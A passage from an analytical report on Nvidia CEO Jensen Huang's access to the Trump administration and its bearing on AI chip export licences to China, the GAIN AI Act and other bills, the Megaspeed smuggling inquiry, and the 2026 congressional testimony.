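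A desire for revenue explains the terms of the two deals better than it explains the first reversal. Cameron places the H20 reversal after the 15% agreement, but the administration told Nvidia in July that sales could resume, and the companies agreed to pay in August. Unless the two sides had discussed money earlier, Trump gave up the restriction before negotiating a payment. For the H200, the payment was part of the approval from the start. Huang testified that Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States", which makes revenue a more plausible motive in December than in July.

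### How many chips reached China

Nvidia did not sell many chips in China after it received permission. Chinese technology companies had already bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025 because they expected the controls that came in April, according to a report in The Information cited by NPR. Later approvals met resistance from the Chinese government, which made its own import decisions and wanted its companies to use Chinese chips.

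The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed applications to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD AI chips to China. BIS approved more than 879,000 of them, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026. Nearly 580,000 were H200s, according to Cameron. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although the Pentagon has designated both as Chinese military companies.

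U.S. records mark these approvals "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In May 2026, Nvidia's financial forecast still assumed no sales to China, Huang said in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, more than eight months after Trump's approval. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing admitted a limited number, and that each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside mainland China.

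Huang's access may therefore have helped Nvidia much less than the approvals suggest. This is weak evidence about whether he influenced Trump, since neither man controlled what Beijing would do.

### The argument over selling to China

Nvidia argues that the United States will lead in AI if the world's developers build on American technology. Developers who write software for one company's chips find it hard to switch, so selling to Chinese customers helps keep them from moving to Huawei. A ban gives Huawei a large market with little foreign competition and revenue it can use to improve its chips and then sell them abroad. Huang said in July 2025 that "every civil model should run best on the U.S. technology stack", meaning American chips and the software built around them. He also argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, so selling it to China gave up little technological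 advantage.

Critics answer that China's alternatives matter more than the H20's rank among Nvidia's chips. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told NPR that the H20 was better than many and perhaps most Chinese chips, and that China could not make enough of its own. The H20 was particularly good at inference, which means running a trained model, and may have been useful for training as well. The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by Nellis and Freifeld, argued that Tencent had already installed H20s at a site for training a large model and had very probably broken the rules on supercomputers by doing so.

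Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had asked for controls on the H20 in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model. Opposition continued after the H200 approval. A witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, warned in House testimony that "myths" were leading policymakers toward "a losing path" (*Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, 2026). Warren later accused Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

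The White House responded to criticism of the H200 decision by distinguishing licensed sales to vetted customers from smuggling to unknown ones. This distinction addresses concern about who receives the chips, but not the possibility that approved buyers such as Tencent may themselves help the Chinese military. Huang replied that older generations of American chips should be allowed to compete abroad when the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that position "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

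Beijing's limits on imports complicate Nvidia's argument. If the Chinese government is determined to move its companies to domestic chips, H200 sales may not keep them on American technology for long, and the companies get the computing power in the meantime. Nvidia can reply that the earlier bans encouraged this determination. Huang's May 2026 warning that China had all the chips it needed is consistent with that reply, but it also weakens the case for selling more and is hard to reconcile with applications for 3.4 million chips.

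### Huang's contacts in 2026 and the data-centre rule

The relationship grew more public in 2026. That spring, Trump had Air Force One pick up Huang in Alaska on the way to a state visit in Beijing. *The Trump-Jensen speakerphone diplomacy* (Chen, 2026) describes a change from "policy friction to a strategic alignment". On 8 October, Trump gave Huang the National Medal of Science, as shown in a photograph in *Trump says Jensen Huang deserves 'second chance'* (Combs, 2026).

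Five weeks later, the administration issued a rule that Nvidia had good commercial reasons to dislike. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China, so they could use the chips without importing them. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned and qualifies for an exclusion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rule took effect on 19 November.

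The rule came out the week after Huang resigned as chief executive over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of inquiries into chip smuggling. It was close to completion before he could have been gone for long, which weakens the case that it came out because he had lost his position. On 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process and suggested that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. Huang also kept Trump's goodwill. Trump called him twice during his absence and said he "would not mind" Huang's return, according to CBS News' *Trump says he "would not mind" if Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang*, and Nvidia soon reinstated him with Trump's help.

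Pressure from Congress over smuggling probably explains the timing better, though it does not explain why the rule was "long-awaited". Access may have helped delay it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes export controls itself. Huang named Lutnick, whose Commerce Department includes BIS, as one of his two main contacts in the administration. If other officials had to bypass Commerce to get the rule written, Huang's access there may have mattered more than his meetings with Trump. But Nvidia's lobbyists had also contacted the Treasury and the National Security Council earlier in 2026, and that did not stop either body from writing the rule.

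Nvidia still did not have permission to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China. On 1 December 2026, Trump played down those restrictions while defending Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*). The same day, Huang told House investigators that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25% of Blackwell sales too.

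## Chip export bills in Congress and the 2026 inquiry into Nvidia

The administration could license the chip sales without Congress's consent, but members who objected could change the law. In 2025 the Senate passed a measure that would have done so, the GAIN AI Act.

### The GAIN AI Act

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the act, and Warren was among its Democratic supporters. It would have required American companies to certify, before selling an advanced AI chip to China or another arms-embargoed country, that they had offered the chip to American buyers first and had no backlog of American orders. The Senate included the act in its version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026.

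Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division supported the bill. Both buy huge numbers of Nvidia chips and would have been supplied before Chinese customers, so they had a commercial reason to back it.

Nvidia argued that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, because the company never made American customers wait in order to supply foreign ones. If so, the certificate should have been little burden. Nvidia's better argument was that the bill created uncertainty, since a late American order could delay a foreign sale that was otherwise ready.

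The company's campaign also called the bill's supporters "A.I. doomers", a dismissive term for people who think AI could cause a catastrophe. Some advocates of chip controls think that, but the label hardly suits Microsoft or Amazon, which were spending heavily to build more AI. The company may have meant it mainly for the White House, where Sacks had criticised "doomer" predictions.

In December 2025, congressional negotiators left the act out of the final NDAA. Bloomberg described this as a lobbying win for Nvidia. But the White House also opposed the act, and Trump's party controlled both chambers, so his opposition might have been enough to keep it out without Nvidia's lobbying.

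These two explanations overlap. If Huang helped persuade Trump and his advisers that selling chips abroad was good for the country, Nvidia was partly responsible for the White House's opposition, though more through access than through lobbying Congress.

Microsoft and Amazon each spent far more on lobbying than Nvidia in 2025 and still lost, so lobbying budgets don't explain the result. However, the filings do not show how much of Microsoft's and Amazon's spending went toward this bill.

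Huang also lobbied senators in person. Fortune reported that most of the Republicans who met him on 3 December 2025 would not discuss the conversation, though a handful called it positive. One of them, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, said Nvidia would love to compete in China again but recognised that export controls mattered for national security. Rounds also said senators remained open to a wide range of policies, which suggests that Huang had not persuaded them to rule out further legislation.

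### The 2026 bills

Nvidia's filings name three other bills that would restrict chip sales. One, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips and would oblige sellers to tell BIS about signs that chips had gone to a buyer or country the licence did not allow. Another, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to renting chips over the internet.

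The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. Its sponsor is Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee. This bill probably threatens Nvidia's approach the most, because persuading the president would no longer be enough to secure those sales.

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres partly overlaps with the Remote Access Security Act. This weakens the case for the bill only somewhat, because an administration can withdraw a rule without a vote but needs Congress to repeal a law.

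Nvidia and AMD reportedly tried to weaken the chip provisions of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, and Warren objected. The companies had good reason to focus on that bill because it was the most likely way for chip restrictions to become law, and because negotiators can remove a measure from the NDAA late and with little public explanation, as they did with the GAIN AI Act.

On 4 December 2026, Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, were still calling on Congress to "pass export control legislation before the end of the year" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

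### Huang's resignation and return

By then Congress was also investigating Nvidia. Questions about Megaspeed became a public controversy in October 2026, and in November Huang resigned as chief executive after reports of an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. According to Mollman, Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed the board to take him back, and the White House communications director, Steven Cheung, told Newsweek that Trump "was totally involved".

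Trump gave his reasons in a CNBC interview, reproduced in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). He called Huang a genius whom the country had to protect, and said that "a very thorough investigation" had found bad judgment but nothing wrong.

The existence of that investigation is in doubt. In *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026), Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had confirmed that nobody from the administration ever contacted him or Nvidia's staff. Officials could have reviewed records without speaking to anyone at Nvidia, but such a review probably could not have been very thorough. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 30 November that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, which is a weaker claim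 than that it had investigated and cleared them.

The reinstatement is strong evidence that Trump valued Huang personally and would spend political effort on him, but only indirect evidence about export policy. It may also have made Huang more dependent on Trump, since a chief executive who partly owes his job to the president would find it hard to refuse him.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's contacts with officials

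The Megaspeed inquiry raises the question of whether Nvidia tried to influence enforcement of the export rules as well as their content. Teter reportedly contacted Commerce Department officials, including agents investigating Megaspeed. Such contact is not improper in itself, because investigators often need information from a company whose products they are tracing. Trying to steer or slow the investigation would be serious, but the reports do not establish that Teter did so. Lobbying filings would not help settle the question, because the disclosure law exempts communications with an agency about a law enforcement investigation.

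CBS News alleged in December that Lutnick and a senior Commerce official had repeatedly blocked scrutiny of foreign companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick called the report "fake news". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for Lutnick's impeachment. Even if the allegation is correct, Lutnick might have acted for his own reasons, such as protecting sales that the administration wanted.

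The two House committees interviewed Huang under oath on 1 December and Teter on 2 December. Huang and Teter gave conflicting accounts of when Huang learned that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025. Huang said he found out "quite a bit later", while Teter said he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted the decision, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Huang also testified that he had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but did not recall the details (pages 42–43 of the transcript).

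Each man had an interest in his own version. Huang repeatedly named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance, customer checks and dealings with government, according to the Republican majority's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). Teter's account puts some of that responsibility back on Huang.

The conflict bears on Nvidia's influence because in 2025 Huang said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" while he argued for looser controls. If he already knew that Nvidia had cut off a customer over diversion concerns, he was withholding relevant information from the debate. That depends on why Nvidia stopped the sales and whether it did so before he made the statement. Huang told the committees that he did not know or recall the reason.

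Both parties say that Huang changed his position on smuggling under oath. Meeks said Huang "now agrees" that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The Republican summary's headline is that he "finally admits" diversion exists, but the text beneath it is more cautious. According to that text, Huang had seen reports of smuggling, did not deny them and called it a "complex problem" (pages 14–16). By the majority's account, then, he stopped denying diversion but did not clearly confirm any particular case. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I made statements that were truthful", as quoted in *6 Key Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee Testimony* (Bell, 2026).

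Mast and Moolenaar made a more serious allegation based on Teter's interview, saying that Nvidia had engaged with the US government after Alice Huang asked for information about Singapore's investigation into Megaspeed. They also said Nvidia had helped Chinese companies such as Alibaba negotiate the security conditions for H200 chips. In their statement, reported by Gooding (2026) in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, they asked whether Huang was having Nvidia take "improper actions" for her and Megaspeed.

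If the chairmen are right about the request, a private relationship led Nvidia to use its government contacts for someone with an interest in the answer. But they do not allege in their statement that Nvidia asked officials to end the inquiry, which is different from asking for information about it. The Alibaba allegation is less striking because suppliers often help customers meet licence terms, although here Nvidia was helping a company that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

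Jensen Huang denied that Alice Huang had ever asked him to oppose tighter export controls or to lobby Trump for sales of H200 or Blackwell chips. He said he had not discussed his conversations with Trump with her. He acknowledged direct contact with senior Chinese officials but said they had never made such requests either. Nothing released from the two interviews contradicts these denials, and he had an obvious commercial reason to seek the sales without being asked.

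### Huang's testimony about Trump and Lutnick

Huang's interview lasted nearly 12 hours and produced a 253-page transcript, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). In *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority also counted 122 uses of "I don't know", so the two phrases together appear about once per page. The chairmen accused him of "willful blindness". Many of the questions concerned his private life, Chinese intelligence and details of individual customers, so the count is a poor measure of how open he was about Trump.

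Huang called his relationship with Trump "respectful" when asked whether they were close, and said, "Whenever he calls I'm at his service." He said he would be just as available to lawmakers. He described his role as giving the president insight, and said helping Trump succeed was an honor and a duty.

Other Nvidia employees usually attended his in-person meetings with Trump and Lutnick, unlike his phone calls with the president. He said that he and Trump rarely texted and that he never emailed him. He met Lutnick a handful of times a year, about as often as he said he spoke with Trump.

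Lutnick has described much more frequent contact, telling CNBC that Trump and Huang discussed selling the H200 to China "more than a dozen times" before the decision, as Asianet Newsable reported. Huang estimated under oath that, before October 2026, they had a handful of conversations a year. The two could be describing different periods, since most of the H200 talks must have taken place in 2025 and Huang may have meant a more typical year. Otherwise, one of them is wrong. Lutnick was not under oath and had some reason to make the decision sound carefully considered, while Huang had reason to make his access sound modest.

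Lutnick also said Huang mainly argued that Chinese developers should use American technology instead of China's own. This account is better evidence that Huang influenced the H200 approval than his testimony about its price, because it comes from a cabinet member and describes repeated persuasion on the decision itself. However, it does not show that Trump would have refused without Huang.

Written records may not resolve the disagreement. Huang said he routinely deleted his messages (page 73) and did not recall whether those included any with Trump or Lutnick. Meeks said the deleted texts "likely included" some with the president. Huang has promised to preserve such messages from now on. Federal law requires the White House and the Commerce Department to keep records of official business, so they may still have copies of the older texts. The phone calls are harder to reconstruct because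 usually only two people heard them.

Huang said that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America (page 238). According to the majority's summary, he also said that he was unfamiliar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the government on them. These positions are hard to reconcile, because whether the sales would be good for the country depends heavily on the chips' military value to China. His deference is also less convincing because the officials he defers to listen to his advice. Meeks complained that the administration had not told Nvidia about its national security concerns, which suggests that Huang may have heard little of the case against the sales.

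### The ballroom gift and the payments on chip sales

Huang acknowledged on 1 December that the White House had solicited Nvidia's $25 million gift to the ballroom project. He said he did not know who had asked for it, but that it was not Trump and, to his knowledge, not Lutnick.

Meeks stressed that the gift came shortly before the administration allowed H200 sales. The solicitation makes that timing look worse for the White House, because officials asked Nvidia for money while it was seeking a decision from them. It doesn't show that Nvidia got the decision in return for the gift, since many companies gave to the ballroom and Nvidia could have felt pressure to contribute without anyone promising it a licence. It would help to know which official asked, because a request from a fundraiser with no role in export policy would be less troubling than one from someone involved in the chip decision.

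Teter testified that the administration "expressed an intent or expectation" that Nvidia would pay under the 15% deal on H20 sales. He said he replied that Nvidia would not, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". He cited the Export Control Reform Act, which bars the government from charging a fee for considering an export licence, and the Constitution's ban on export taxes. He said Nvidia shipped only a few H20s after the deal and paid nothing on them.

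If Teter is right, the government got no money from Nvidia for allowing H20 sales to resume. That would weaken the view that Nvidia bought the July 2025 reversal with a share of its revenue, although the administration may have expected payment when it announced the terms. It would also mean that a bargain between Trump and Huang did not necessarily bind Nvidia once its lawyers had considered it.

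Teter and Huang also give different accounts of Huang's role in the fee talks. Huang said he bargained with Trump over the rate in the H200 deal. Teter recalled Trump "casting around" and asking what an additional charge of 5, 10, 15 or 25% would do, and Huang explaining the commercial consequences. They may have been describing different conversations. Teter also had a legal reason to prefer his version, because a company that believes the law forbids such a fee would rather have explained its effects than negotiated its size.

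### White House contact before the interviews

Meeks said the White House gave Huang guidance before he testified, including a reminder to be "thoughtful" in his answers, and called this "a thinly veiled attempt" to limit what he said. Teter testified that his attorneys had received a White House letter with an instruction about executive privilege, which lets a president keep some executive branch communications confidential. He said that he had not read the letter, that he knew of no authority the White House had to instruct him, and that the instruction had not restricted his answers.

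Presidents of both parties have tried to protect confidential discussions, and advice to be thoughtful is mild. Still, Huang had reasons to be careful even without that advice, because he was a private citizen describing his conversations with a president who had just helped him get his job back. The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) described him as largely evasive but said his responses showed a close relationship with the White House.

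Trump said on 4 December that he saw nothing criminal in Huang's Senate testimony. He conceded that senators of both parties had been rough on Huang and that "he deserved it perhaps". Huang and Teter have given sworn accounts for Nvidia, but the officials they dealt with have not given theirs. Lutnick is due to testify publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorised its chairman, Tim Scott, to subpoena him if he does not appear.
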